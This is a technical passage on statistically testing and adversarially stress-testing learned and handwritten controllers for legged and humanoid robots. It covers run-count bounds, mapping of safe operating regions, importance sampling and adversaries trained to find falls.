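Other accidents in 2026 call for different properties. In February, a humanoid about 1.6 m tall left its preset path at a shopping centre in Chengdu and knocked over an elderly spectator, China Newsweek reports. The property "the robot always stays inside the marked area" would have covered that case. In March, a dancing robot in a Shaanxi shopping mall hit a child in the face with its arm and continued its routine, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026). That case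 needs a property about what the robot does after contact, such as "after any unexpected contact, the limbs stop within a fixed time".

These properties are not difficult to write, but their thresholds have no agreed values. An amusement-park manager told China Newsweek, under a pseudonym, that the industry has no common standard and that nobody has settled on a safe distance between a robot and a child. The manager said that keeping the audience back depends on each operator's self-discipline.

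## Testing in sampled scenarios and counting the trials

Once a safety property and an operational design domain are written down, the most direct check is to run the controller many times in that domain and count the violations. The tester needs only a way to start the robot in a chosen condition and record what it does. This black-box test doesn't require access to the network's weights, so it works for both learned and handwritten controllers.

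In *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026), Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues at ANYbotics report that rare but consequential failures can persist in a learned walking policy even when its average performance is high. Testers therefore need to know how rare a failure has to be before a given number of runs would probably miss it.

### Four choices before the first run

The tester first chooses the state space, the list of quantities that define a test case. In their 2022 tests of legged robots, Weng and colleagues used two or three quantities at a time, such as the current speed, the commanded speed and the slope. Anything left off the list, such as ground friction or which foot is on the ground at the start, can still vary between runs, but the tester doesn't report results separately for each value. Researchers have not agreed on a list for legged robots.

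Weng and colleagues included only falls in the failure set, so a robot that ignored a new speed command but stayed upright passed.

The sampling distribution sets how often each kind of case comes up. A uniform distribution gives every combination of speed and slope the same chance. A tester who knows how customers use the robot can instead sample common manoeuvres more often. Either way, each case must be an independent draw, because the calculation of the number of runs relies on independence.

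Finally, the tester chooses the stopping rule before running any trials. Someone who stops whenever the results look good will approve bad controllers at a higher rate than calculated.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a randomly chosen run has probability p of ending in failure. The probability that N independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)^N. The tester wants to reject any controller whose p is above a tolerance ε. Such a controller gets through N runs without a failure with probability at most (1 − ε)^N, so the tester makes N large enough to bring this down to a small number β:

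(1 − ε)^N ≤ β

Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − ε) ≤ ln β. Because ln(1 − ε) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε)

For ε = 0.02 and β = 0.001, ln β / ln(1 − ε) = −6.908 / −0.0202 = 341.9, so the tester needs 342 runs without a failure. Lowering ε to 0.001 raises the number to 6,905.

| Tolerated failure rate ε | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
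| 0.05 | 59 | 90 | 135 |
| 0.02 | 149 | 228 | 342 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |

Increasing confidence takes fewer extra runs than demonstrating a lower failure rate. Reducing β from 0.05 to 0.001 takes 2.3 times as many runs, while reducing ε by a factor of ten takes about ten times as many. *Towards Guaranteed Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems with Scenario Sampling* (2021) applies the bound to cars and works through the case that needs 4,603 runs.

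A confidence β of 99.9 per cent means that a controller that fails in more than 2 per cent of runs would pass this test at most once in a thousand attempts. It is not the probability that the controller is good. The 2 per cent limit is also lenient. If each run lasts ten seconds, 342 runs amount to 57 minutes of walking, and a 2 per cent failure rate would mean about seven falls an hour.

If a test is stopped after m clean runs, the tester can rearrange the formula to bound the failure probability by ε = 1 − β^(1/m), with confidence 1 − β. With β = 0.001, 100 clean runs show only that the failure probability is at most 6.7 per cent, with 99.9 per cent confidence.

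The formula applies only to tests with no failures. A tester who wants to allow one failure has to decide this before testing, and needs 458 runs instead of 342 for the same ε and β. Restarting the count after a failure, with the same controller and domain, doesn't give the same guarantee, because each restart gives a bad controller another chance to pass by luck.

### Mapping the safe part of the domain

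After a failure, the developer still needs to know in which part of the domain they can claim the controller is safe. In *A Formal Characterization of Black-Box System Safety Performance with Scenario Sampling*, Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021) argue that the usual test results don't show this. A failure rate is one number for the whole domain, so it doesn't show where the failures are. Falsification, a deliberate search for failures, produces counterexamples but doesn't describe safety across the domain.

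Their alternative is the almost safe set, which the 2022 work adapted to legged robots. A set Φ of starting states is almost safe if the robot fails from at most a fraction ε of them. Testers can't try every speed in a continuous range, so they cover Φ with small boxes and start runs only from the centres. For each quantity, the resolution δ is the distance from a box's centre to its edge. For changes of speed, Weng and colleagues set δ to 0.2 m/s for both the current and the commanded speed.

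The share ε counts only box centres, not every state inside the boxes, so the choice of centres matters. Boxes centred on 0 and 0.4 m/s would cover all speeds from −0.2 to 0.6 m/s at that resolution. Testing only those centres would have missed the fall at 0.2 m/s of the robot that withstood pushes at 0 and 0.4 m/s.

The algorithm of Weng and colleagues takes the whole domain as its first candidate for Φ and keeps correcting it:

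1. Cover the domain with boxes, list their centres, and set the count of clean runs to zero.
2. Pick a centre at random and run the robot from it.
3. If the robot fails, remove the states on that run from the candidate set, along with all states that earlier runs linked to them. Put the states of the failed run on a recheck list and reset the count to zero.
4. As long as the recheck list has entries, take one off and start the next run from the remaining centre nearest to it, instead of from a random centre.
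5. If the robot succeeds but passes through states outside the candidate set, add those states, record the link to where the robot came from, and reset the count.
6. If the robot succeeds, the set has not changed and the recheck list is empty, add one to the count. Stop when the count reaches ln β / ln(1 − ε).

The algorithm removes linked states because if a robot can move from state A to state B and falls from B, it may also fall from A. The recheck list concentrates runs near known failures, where the edge of the safe region probably lies. The final count grows only when the list is empty, so these deliberately chosen runs don't distort it.

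A simpler rule would delete the whole box around any starting state from which the robot fails. *Towards Guaranteed Safety Assurance* shows that this rule can permanently delete safe states, because a robot that fails from the centre of a box may not fail from everywhere in it. The paper's version covers the remaining set again with smaller and smaller boxes.

The search also weakens the statistical guarantee, because the bound holds only for a single candidate set that the tester fixed in advance. The algorithm tries many candidates, and each new one is another chance for a bad set to pass by luck, so the probability of accepting a bad set can exceed β. A cautious assessor would make no further changes to the finished set and draw 342 new runs from it.

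### Six controllers on three robots

Weng and colleagues applied the algorithm to six controllers in simulation. The robots were Rabbit, a two-legged machine that moves only in a vertical plane; Cassie, a two-legged robot that walks in three dimensions; and Digit, a humanoid. Four controllers were learned. Three of these, one for each robot, combined reinforcement learning with a mathematical model of the gait. The fourth, for Cassie, was a recurrent network (one with a memory of earlier inputs) trained with PPO. The other two controllers, for Cassie and Digit, used the gait model with feedback rules that engineers wrote.

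Mapping a set for the learned Digit controller took a manageable 619 runs on average, across 15 searches over three state spaces, and each run lasted at most ten seconds. About 116 of those runs ended in a fall or failed to start properly, and the final 342 clean runs made up more than half the total. For two of the test series, ε is 0.05 in the paper's text but 0.02 in its figure captions. The 342 runs match 0.02, since 0.05 would need only 135.

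In the first series, each robot walked at a steady speed and was then commanded to change speed. The learned Rabbit controller could accelerate to 1.5 m/s but fell easily when commanded to slow abruptly from 1.5 to 0.2 m/s. The Cassie controller that combined learning with the gait model was unsafe when it stopped or accelerated suddenly. Only the learned Digit controller and Cassie's recurrent policy handled both speeding up and slowing down throughout their ranges.

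The almost safe sets of the two handwritten controllers were similar in size, but the controllers had opposite abilities to handle abrupt acceleration and braking. Similar failure rates could have made them look interchangeable, even though one might suit a site that the other did not. On slopes, the handwritten Digit controller's set lay entirely inside the learned controller's set, so the learned controller was safer there by any measure.

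Repeating the searches gave consistent maps. For speed changes, five searches on each controller with different random seeds produced identical sets at β = 0.001. At β = 0.01, the intersection of the five sets was at least 0.9 times the size of their union for every controller.

The second series switched the commanded speed back and forth between a low and a high value at different frequencies. Cassie's recurrent policy was safe at low frequencies, where it had time to follow each change, and at high frequencies, where it stayed near its current speed. It fell in a band of intermediate frequencies, whatever its starting speed. Weng and colleagues report that the manufacturer's controller on the physical Digit had a similar fault. Frequently moving the joystick back and forth could make the robot fall, though a firmware update seems to have fixed the problem.

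Another series of tests pushed Cassie from different directions while it walked under the learned, model-based controller. Although its left and right legs match, the robot coped better with pushes from the left at 0.2 m/s and with pushes from the right at 0.4 m/s. Twenty further runs without pushes suggested a reason. The robot drifted slightly left at the lower speed and slightly right at the higher one, by less than 5 cm in ten seconds, so at each speed it coped better with pushes that opposed its drift. The drift was too small to justify rejecting the controller, but in these tests it helped indicate which pushes were more likely to topple the robot.

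### Why a harder push can be the safer one

A walking robot can be in more danger under a smaller load than under a larger one, both in simulation and on hardware. Engineers often test a structure at its maximum load because a smaller load strains it less, but this works only if the danger is monotonic, meaning that it always rises with the load.

In *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor*, Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2023) used a pneumatic ram to strike a real Digit robot 36 times while the robot stepped in place. With a partly learned controller, the robot recovered from an impact at 3.214 m/s and fell after one at 3.216 m/s. With the manufacturer's controller, it fell after an impact at 3.89 m/s but recovered from one at 4.23 m/s.

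A difference of 0.002 m/s is far too small to explain a fall, so something else must have differed between the two impacts, possibly their timing. The testers recorded, but did not control, which foot was on the ground and whether the other was rising or descending. A push is easier to absorb when a foot is free to step sideways or backwards than when that foot has just landed. Feedback can also make a robot survive a strong push but fall after a moderate one, if the strong push triggers a large corrective step and the moderate push triggers one that is too small. The falls of Cassie's recurrent policy at intermediate frequencies fit this pattern, because the policy began to respond to each command but did not have time to finish.

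Passing at the highest speed, the steepest slope and the strongest push is weak evidence that a controller will pass at the values in between. A tester also cannot find the largest push the robot survives by repeatedly halving the interval between a pass and a fall, because that method assumes a single threshold. Each case needs more than one trial, since the result can depend on where the robot is in its stride. If a push topples the robot 30 per cent of the time, the robot will still pass three trials in a row with probability 0.34.

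Experience with other robots is also an unreliable guide to the dangerous cases, because a push that topples one robot may leave another standing. In *On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing*, Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022) prove that when the tester knows nothing about a robot and treats every possible response to every test case as equally likely, no order of trying the same cases reaches a given result faster, on average, than any other.

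Real robots obey physics and their controllers have structure, so the theorem's condition never holds exactly. The paper acknowledges that targeted searches succeed on particular systems, and a trained adversary can learn the weaknesses of the controller it is trained against. The theorem is more relevant to fixed lists of difficult cases. A list that exposed the faults of an earlier policy may miss those of a retrained one, so testers also need some random sampling.

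### Making rare failures appear more often

Random sampling becomes expensive when failures are rare. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one run in 100,000 fails, a tester needs about 300,000 clean runs. Importance sampling reduces the number by drawing dangerous cases more often than they occur in service, then correcting for the excess. Let p(x) be the probability of case x in service, q(x) its probability in the test, and ψ(x) equal 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise. The estimated risk after n runs is

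r = (1/n) × Σ ψ(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Suppose strong pushes make up 1 per cent of pushes in service. An ordinary test of 1,000 runs would include about ten strong pushes. The tester instead uses strong pushes in half the runs, so each run with a strong push gets a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 and each run with a gentle push gets a weight of 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98. If 100 of the 500 strong pushes cause falls and none of the gentle ones do, the estimated fall rate in service is 100 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.002 per push. This estimate uses data from 100 falls, while an ordinary test of 1,000 runs would have produced about two.

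The saving depends on guessing correctly which cases are dangerous. A single fall after a gentle push would add 1.98 / 1,000 to the estimate and almost double it. Such surprises are likely, because a robot's failures don't simply increase with the size of the push. The formula also requires p, the mix of cases in service, which nobody has established for legged robots. In *Repeatable and Reliable Efforts of Accelerated Risk Assessment in Robot Testing*, Capito, Castillo and Weng (2024) had to assume a bell-shaped distribution for p and a uniform one for q.

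They mainly address a different problem: two laboratories running the same test can report different risks. Testers commonly stop when the margin of error falls below a set fraction of the estimate, and chance affects when that happens. When Capito and colleagues repeated a published test of a self-driving algorithm 100 times, they got 100 different estimates. The number of runs needed was also unpredictable. The longest test of one driving algorithm took nearly 90,000 runs, and the longest test of another took about 4,000.

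In the revised procedure, the tester calculates the number of runs beforehand from the difference between p and q and the highest risk expected among the robots under test. The tester also divides the scale from 0 to 1 into intervals and reports the midpoint of the interval that contains the raw estimate. If all laboratories use the same intervals, raw estimates of 0.231 and 0.238 produce the same published figure unless a boundary falls between them.

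Capito and colleagues tried the method on a simulated Rabbit with one learned and one model-based controller, varying the strength and frequency of pushes. With 10,939 runs per test, each controller got the same result in all 35 repetitions, and the learned controller had the higher risk. They then tested each controller 35 times with the usual stopping rule and compared every result for one with every result for the other. The ranking was reversed in 35 of the 1,225 pairs, so a buyer relying on one test of each could have chosen the riskier controller.

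The agreement required a large loss of precision. With the chosen settings, the intervals were about 0.29 wide, and the method guaranteed only that the reported risk was within 0.2 of the true value and that two tests would agree at least 60 per cent of the time. In practice the tests agreed far more often, but a figure that may be off by 20 percentage points cannot show whether a robot falls once in a thousand runs or once in a hundred thousand.

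*Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query*, by Weng, Capito and colleagues (2025), reduces the testing effort by basing the number of runs on how much the results vary. They measured how closely a learned policy on the Unitree G1 humanoid followed its speed commands, with an error score from 0 (perfect) to 1. Forty simulated tests, which used four ways of choosing the commands, all gave a score of 0.47. The most efficient way needed 442 runs, while ordinary random sampling needed up to 650. Two tests on the real robot a week apart both gave 0.39, after 240 and 222 runs. The first took three days, which shows why few laboratories attempt thousands of runs on hardware.

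The difference between 0.47 and 0.39 is weak support for what they call a clear discrepancy between the simulator and reality. Their settings imply reporting intervals about 0.076 wide, so the two scores are the midpoints of neighbouring intervals, and the underlying errors could be much closer together than the scores. The stated guarantee is that each score is within 0.078 of the true value, so the two true values could even be equal. The repetitions do show that different testers can get the same answer from a walking humanoid with a few hundred runs.

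Another technique, splitting, makes failures more frequent without changing the distribution of cases. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) applies it to driving controllers and measures closeness to failure with a temporal-logic score like the STL robustness score. For a walking robot, a tester might run 1,000 simulations and keep the 100 whose score drops below 0.2. The tester would then copy these to make 1,000 again, restart the copies partway through with fresh randomness, and keep the 100 whose score drops below 0.1. If 100 of the next 1,000 drop below zero, violating the property, the estimated risk is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

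According to *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026), the efficiency of splitting depends strongly on where the tester sets these levels. For legged robots, the score itself may be a bigger problem than the levels. Splitting works well when a run approaches failure gradually, as when the trunk slowly leans over. It helps little when a foot slips on a robot that looks stable, because the score doesn't reflect the danger until the fall has begun.

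### What the count leaves out

All these figures depend on the sampling distribution. Suppose a controller fails in 2 per cent of uniformly chosen cases, and all the failures occur during sudden stops from full speed. If the robot makes such stops ten times as often in service as in the test, its failure rate can reach 20 per cent. The test puts no bound on the failure rate in conditions it never includes, such as ice, however many runs the tester completes.

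More runs don't correct errors in the simulator either. By simulating thousands of robots in parallel, a laboratory can accumulate thousands of hours without a failure in an afternoon, which makes the statistical uncertainty tiny. But if the simulator overestimates the grip of a rubber foot on wet steel, every run contains the same error, and only measurements on the real robot can reveal it.

Adding quantities to the state space makes the test more realistic but multiplies the number of combinations. In one push test on Cassie, Weng and colleagues allowed 81 values for the forward force and 41 for the sideways force, or 3,321 combinations. Adding ten slopes and ten friction values would raise that to 332,100. The sample-size bound stays the same, so 342 runs without a failure would still support the claim that at most 2 per cent of cases fail. But 2 per cent would now be more than 6,600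 combinations, and 342 runs can test only about one in a thousand of the total. Mapping which combinations are safe takes many more runs, because the number of box centres grows exponentially with the number of quantities.

A tester can keep the map small by letting friction vary at random without recording it. The result is an average over the frictions in the simulator. A controller that never falls on dry concrete but often falls on wet tiles could pass if the test contained few wet tiles. The map would also not show which floor to avoid.

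### Counting hours in service

Once robots are at work, operators record hours and not separate runs. The same reasoning applies if falls occur independently at a constant rate λ per hour. The probability of no falls in T hours is then exp(−λT). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that T clean hours leave plausible at 95 per cent confidence:

λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T

After 1,000 hours without a fall, the upper bound is about 0.003 falls per hour. At that rate, a robot that works 20 hours a week could still fall about three times a year. One fall during the 1,000 hours raises the bound to about 0.0047 falls per hour.

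By this measure, short demonstrations rule out only high fall rates. After Miki and colleagues' 78-minute mountain walk without a fall, a rate of up to 2.3 falls per hour is still plausible. Showing that a robot falls less than once in 10,000 hours takes about 30,000 hours without a fall, or almost three and a half years of nonstop walking by one robot. Serious injuries should be much rarer than falls. Weng and colleagues cite an estimate that self-driving cars would need to drive at least hundreds of millions of miles safely to demonstrate their reliability on deaths and injuries, and they expect legged robots to need data on a similar scale.

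A fleet can collect the hours faster. Ten robots walking 100 hours each count the same as one walking 1,000, if the robots, software and working conditions are alike. The assumption of a constant rate is harder to satisfy, because joints wear, floors get wet in winter, and a new customer may have steeper stairs. Hours on level corridors don't count towards a claim about stairs, and hours with an earlier policy don't count towards a retrained one, because retraining can remove one weakness and create another.

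## Searching for the disturbances that make the robot fall

Random tests can estimate how often a controller fails, but they are a poor way to find failures that occur only after several small disturbances in a particular order. Falsification is better suited to finding these failures. The tester sets limits on the disturbances, and an algorithm uses the results of earlier runs to choose disturbances for later runs that are more likely to violate a safety property.

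A targeted search can find a fall in far fewer episodes than random testing. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested simulated humanoids whose only task was to stay standing. A typical one fell about once in 110,000 episodes from random starting poses. The team trained a second network to predict falls from the starting pose, using data from earlier in training, when the humanoid fell more often. They then drew a batch of random poses, ran only the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the humanoid fell, which took about 33 episodes. The method relies on the early versions' failures being related to those of the finished one.

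A walking robot meets disturbances all the time, so testing them involves many more choices than testing a single starting pose. Six disturbance values, updated 50 times a second, make 3,000 numbers in ten seconds, far too many to search by trying combinations. Shi and colleagues therefore trained an adversary that sets the next disturbance on every cycle based on the robot's state. They tested it on two controllers for ANYmal, the simple blind policy from Rudin and colleagues' code and the much stronger policy that Miki and colleagues' robot had used to cross a Swiss mountain.

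### What the adversary may change

The adversary's disturbances need limits, because a push of 10,000 newtons will topple any robot and the developer will learn nothing from the fall. For the stronger policy, Shi and colleagues used their experience of operating robots in the field to choose three channels of attack and a limit for each.

| Channel | Limit | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Commanded velocity | ±0.5 m/s forwards and sideways, ±0.5 rad/s turning | Erratic commands from a user or navigation software |
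| Estimated orientation of the trunk | ±3 degrees in roll, pitch and yaw | Errors in the robot's own estimate of how it is leaning |
| Force on the feet | ±15 N | Stumbling and slipping |

Fifteen newtons is roughly the weight of 1.5 kg. Each disturbance could change by at most a tenth of its maximum per control cycle, so it took at least 0.2 seconds to rise from zero to that maximum. The adversary could not alter the joint-angle readings, because modern joint sensors have negligible errors.

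### Rewarding the fall itself

The adversary learns by PPO, like the controller it attacks. It maximises

E[ Σ γᵗ (−alive + hints) ] − λ × ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × …

where "alive" is 1 for every step on which the robot has not yet failed. Each such step costs the adversary a point, so it does best by toppling the robot quickly. The hints are small rewards for tilting the trunk, shaking it and driving the joint torques over their limits. They tell the adversary that it is getting closer before it has caused its first fall. Without the tilt and shaking terms, training took 650 iterations instead of 240, and without the torque term it took 720, but the adversary still succeeded both times. Without the "alive" term it failed.

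Shi and colleagues tried training the adversary on the negative of the controller's reward, but this failed because it rewards the adversary for bad walking rather than for falls. Suppose disturbances reduce the robot's reward to −0.2 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, keeping the robot stumbling indefinitely gives the adversary a return of 0.2 × 100 = 20. If the robot falls, the episode ends and the adversary receives no further reward.

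The last part of the formula is a smoothness penalty. Without it, the adversary flips each disturbance between its extremes, which real sensor errors rarely do. W₁, W₂ and so on are the weights of the adversary's layers, and ‖W‖ is the largest sum of absolute weights feeding any one neuron in a layer. The product of these sums is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, the most that its output can change per unit change in its input. If three layers have sums of 2, 1.5 and 2, the product is 6, so changing each input by at most 0.01 changes each output by at most 0.06. Raising λ penalizes abrupt reactions more heavily, so the disturbances vary about as smoothly as the robot's own motion.

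### Small disturbances in simulation and on the robot

For the simple policy, the adversary could only push the trunk horizontally, with up to 100 N along each axis, while the simulated robot walked on flat ground at 0.4 m/s. Shi and colleagues compared the adversary with four standard push tests that used the same force limits: a constant random push, a new random push every two seconds, a push of maximum strength in a random direction every two seconds, and a single impact lasting 0.2 seconds. The adversary made the robot fall every time, while none of the four standard tests caused a fall in 1,000 trials.

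These results are consistent. A thousand trials without a fall show, with 95 per cent confidence, that random pushes of the tested kind topple the robot less than 0.3 per cent of the time, but the trials did not include pushes that respond to the robot's stride. Since one of the standard tests already used maximum force, the adversary's advantage must come from when and where it pushes.

With the stronger policy, the robot withstood false commands, orientation errors and forces on the feet when each was applied alone within its limits, but any two together made it fall. Perhaps one disturbance uses up the margin that the robot needs to absorb the other. *SafeFall* (2025), a project on limiting the damage when humanoids fall, identified six main causes of falls in hardware experiments and found that real falls typically involve several at once, such as sensor drift combined with a push. A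 controller that has passed separate tests for pushes, sensor noise and commands may therefore still fail when all three disturbances occur together.

Shi and colleagues then repeated the attack on a real ANYmal. They could not reproduce the forces on the feet, so they used only false commands and orientation errors. With errors of up to 3 degrees, the robot lost its balance on flat ground, and a safety stop engaged before it hit the floor. When they scaled the errors down to 2 degrees, it kept its balance. Both outcomes matched the simulator's predictions. This threshold applies only to this attack, and an adversary trained from the start with a 2-degree limit might find a different sequence that makes the robot fall.

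On stairs, the simulated adversary used false commands to turn the robot towards the edge of a step before trying to topple it. On flat ground, it attacked without turning the robot first. A tester who examines commands and terrain separately would miss this kind of failure.

Handwritten controllers are vulnerable too, even when an engineer can read their equations. An adversary with the same limits on commands and orientation errors toppled a simulated Unitree A1, a small quadruped, that was running an open-source model predictive controller.

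### A hundred people with joysticks

Developers usually look for weaknesses by pushing the robot and watching. To see how well this works, Shi and colleagues invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to topple a simulated robot running the simple policy. The volunteers used joysticks to push the trunk with up to 100 N on each axis and to override the sideways and turning commands. After learning the controls, each volunteer had five minutes to try.

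Three of them succeeded. Their robots stayed up for 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds on average, compared with 1.38 seconds under the adversary. The adversary also caused more violent falls. To make the comparison fair, this adversary had no joint measurements and could change its disturbances only five times a second.

The comparison still favours the adversary, which practised on the same controller for a whole training run. A professional tester with a week might do much better than a volunteer with five minutes. But the volunteers had more than eight hours between them, and 97 of them would have reported that the controller could not be knocked over, even though its training had included no random pushes to make it robust.

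### Finding more than one weakness

Each adversary tends to settle on a single strategy, so a developer who repairs the weakness it exploits learns nothing about other weaknesses. Shi and colleagues found additional failures by changing the adversary's reward. One adversary made the trunk strike a front leg, and another overloaded a knee motor by making the robot land on a single foot. Each adversary tested a different safety property, so an assessor checking five properties should expect to train at least five adversaries.

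A single search can also collect different kinds of failure. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (Esquerre-Pourtère, Kim and Park, 2025) does this by changing the ground instead of pushing the robot. Sixty-four numbers describe the bumps and platforms of each terrain. The algorithm sorts terrains into cells by the problems they cause the robot, for example mainly stumbling, drifting off course or landing too hard. It keeps the most dangerous terrain in each cell and modifies the stored terrains to fill more cells. A terrain that causes a new kind of problem is therefore kept even if others are more dangerous.

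The search took about eight hours on two consumer graphics cards and produced 930 terrains for a learned controller on a simulated Cassie. The robot's pelvis hit the ground on 598 of them. Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues ran the robot 20 times on every terrain from slightly different starting states and favoured terrains that consistently gave it trouble, since a failure that appears only once is hard to diagnose. They were surprised to find that the robot consistently veered to one side on a narrow platform only when the platform had a particular width, which a handmade test course would probably not have included.

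### Attack, retrain and attack again

A developer can add the disturbances that make a robot fall to its training. Shi and colleagues continued training from the existing weights with the same reward, but replaced some of the random disturbances with the adversary's. They then trained a new adversary against the improved policy. The old adversary was no longer a fair test because the policy was trained against it.

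The researchers showed why one round of retraining may not be enough, using a policy they had deliberately trained badly. The random pushes in its training came only from within 45 degrees of straight ahead or behind, so it had no practice with sideways pushes. The first adversary toppled it by pushing it to one side. After retraining, it coped better with pushes in that direction, but a second adversary toppled it by pushing it to the other side. It resisted pushes in both directions better only after a second round of retraining.

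The adversary took part in 5 per cent of the training episodes for the stronger policy. A much larger share can make a policy too cautious, because the robot falls so often under attack. A new adversary failed to topple the robot under the retrained policy, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. The real robot also withstood 5-degree attacks while an operator applied further disturbances. It kept its footing on a wet whiteboard, where it quickly lost its balance under the original policy.

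These improvements reduced performance very little. The average error in following commands rose by 0.002 m/s on flat ground, 0.008 m/s on stairs and 0.006 m/s on scattered stones, and it fell by 0.006 m/s on rough terrain. Average joint torque rose by at most 0.42 newton-metres and fell by 1.76 on rough terrain.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, applied the idea to the Unitree G1 and tried to reduce the over-caution. Their adversary is penalised for every step on which it interferes, so it learns to attack at vulnerable moments, such as the transition from flat ground to stairs. An adversary that interfered all the time caused more falls, but the policy trained against it performed worse in undisturbed conditions than one trained with ordinary domain randomisation. The penalty needs tuning, because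 a policy learns little from an adversary that hardly ever attacks.

On the real G1, Zhang and colleagues made 20 attempts on each kind of ground.

| Ground | Successes with domain randomisation | Successes with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 11 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Stairs | 9 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Gravel | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Sand | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Grass | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

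Chance alone would rarely produce a difference as large as the one on stairs, but the three extra successes on grass could easily be luck. The improvement matters because nobody was attacking the robot in these trials, so practice against artificial disturbances also helped it on ordinary ground.

Failures can also guide the choice of training terrain. *FCTS* (Parameswaran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) runs a quadruped's policy 512 times on each test terrain and finds the place where it most often stops. A language model receives the shape of the ground there, the robot's posture and the reason the attempt ended, and writes new terrains that reproduce and vary the difficulty. Half of each training run uses older terrains so that the policy keeps its existing skills. On courses built from scans of real construction sites, the resulting policies completed 85.8 per cent of attempts at medium difficulty,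 compared with 28.4 per cent for the best competing method. On a hard course they completed 44.7 per cent, compared with 14.9 per cent. They still failed more than half of those attempts, so repairing failures one after another does not by itself make a controller fit for a site.

### Cheaper searches

Training an adversary takes a lot of simulation, and the developer has to repeat it for every new version of the controller. Two methods from 2026 look for failures with less effort. Neither searches for a sequence of disturbances, so they complement an adversary rather than replace it.

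In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) choose only the starting state. Many earlier methods look for starting states that give a low reward. This works badly for a well-trained policy, because almost every run scores highly. In one of their tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart, every successful run earns the same reward, so the reward does not show which runs came close to failure.

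Their method uses the difficulty of the task instead. A humanoid that starts further from its balanced pose has a harder job, so the search begins at the extremes of the allowed range. It then places each new test as far as possible from the nearest earlier one. If the range runs from 0 to 1 and 0.3 and 0.8 have been tested, the next test is at 0, which is 0.3 from the nearest test, rather than at the midpoint 0.55, which is only 0.25 away. Spreading the tests evenly matters because legged robots can survive a hard case and fail an easier one.

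| Task | Average tests to first failure, random | Average tests to first failure, difficulty-guided |
|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 491.5 | 62.65 |
| Simulated walking humanoid | 1,261.3 | 524.9 |

The averages come from 20 repetitions, and the humanoid figure probably overstates the saving. The humanoid fell 112 times in 100,000 random tests, or once in about 893, so random testing seems to have needed more tests than usual to find a fall in the 20 repetitions. If random testing needs 893 tests, the guided search saves about 41 per cent rather than the measured 58 per cent. The guided search's advantage over two of the reward-guided methods on the humanoid was not statistically significant.

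*OneSteer* (2026) finds likely failures without simulating any motion. It is a motion-tracking controller for the G1 that turns random noise, the robot's state and the next part of a recorded human movement into a short plan. The noise carries no information about the movement, so a perfectly trained network would produce nearly the same plan for any noise. If different noise produces clearly different plans, the network has probably not learned that movement well.

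The developer feeds in several noise samples for the same moment and measures the spread of the resulting plans. If four plans put the knee at 40, 41, 40 and 41 degrees, the standard deviation is 0.5 degrees. If they put it at 20, 35, 50 and 65, it is about 17. The method averages this spread over the joints and over the planned future. The score is the 95th percentile across the recording, so a short difficult passage is enough to flag a long clip.

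The controller failed on 537 of 7,884 recordings, or 6.8 per cent. It failed on 91 per cent of the recordings with scores in the top 2 per cent. Simulating each recording five times took 11 to 28 times as much compute as scoring it, and simulating it once took 2.4 times as much. Further training on 329 flagged recordings fixed 48 per cent of the failures, while training on 329 recordings drawn at random from the same pool fixed 35 per cent. Part of both figures is due to chance, since 12 per cent of the failures disappeared when the developers ran the unchanged controller again.

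This works well for choosing training material but is a weak basis for approving a controller. The top 2 per cent contained only about 27 per cent of the failures. *OneSteer* also warns that the score is not a calibrated probability and can be low even when the plan is wrong, because the plans may all contain the same mistake. The method also needs a controller that generates plans from noise, which most walking policies don't do.

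### Are the attacks realistic?

Shi and colleagues found that ANYmal's error in estimating its own orientation can be about as large in ordinary walking as the errors that toppled it. They compared the robot's estimate with a motion-capture system while it crossed a flat indoor floor, and the error peaked at almost 3 degrees. Earlier research had found larger errors on uneven or slippery ground. Shi and colleagues use this measurement to answer developers who might object that no customer's robot will ever face an opponent that watches its joints and times each error to do the most harm.

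The measurement shows whether errors of that size occur, but not how often they follow a harmful sequence and coincide with harmful commands. Shi and colleagues call the risk in operation "non-negligible" but do not estimate it. The attack is strong evidence that the original policy had little margin on flat ground, but it does not show how many falls a customer should expect.

Adaptive stress testing addresses the objection by searching for the most probable failure. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a learning adversary that chooses the disturbances, as in the attacks on ANYmal, but earns more reward for likely failures than for far-fetched ones. An early application was to find the most likely ways a mid-air collision could happen under a prototype avoidance system for aircraft. Applying the method to a legged robot is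 again difficult because nobody has established how often each disturbance occurs in service.

A tester without those frequencies can still report the smallest disturbance limit at which the attack works. Shi and colleagues did this for pushes on several kinds of terrain. A policy trained without random pushes fell at the lowest force limits, one trained with random pushes withstood more, and one retrained against an adversary withstood the most. An engineer who knows the site can compare such a limit with the forces and sensor errors expected there.

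### What a failed search proves

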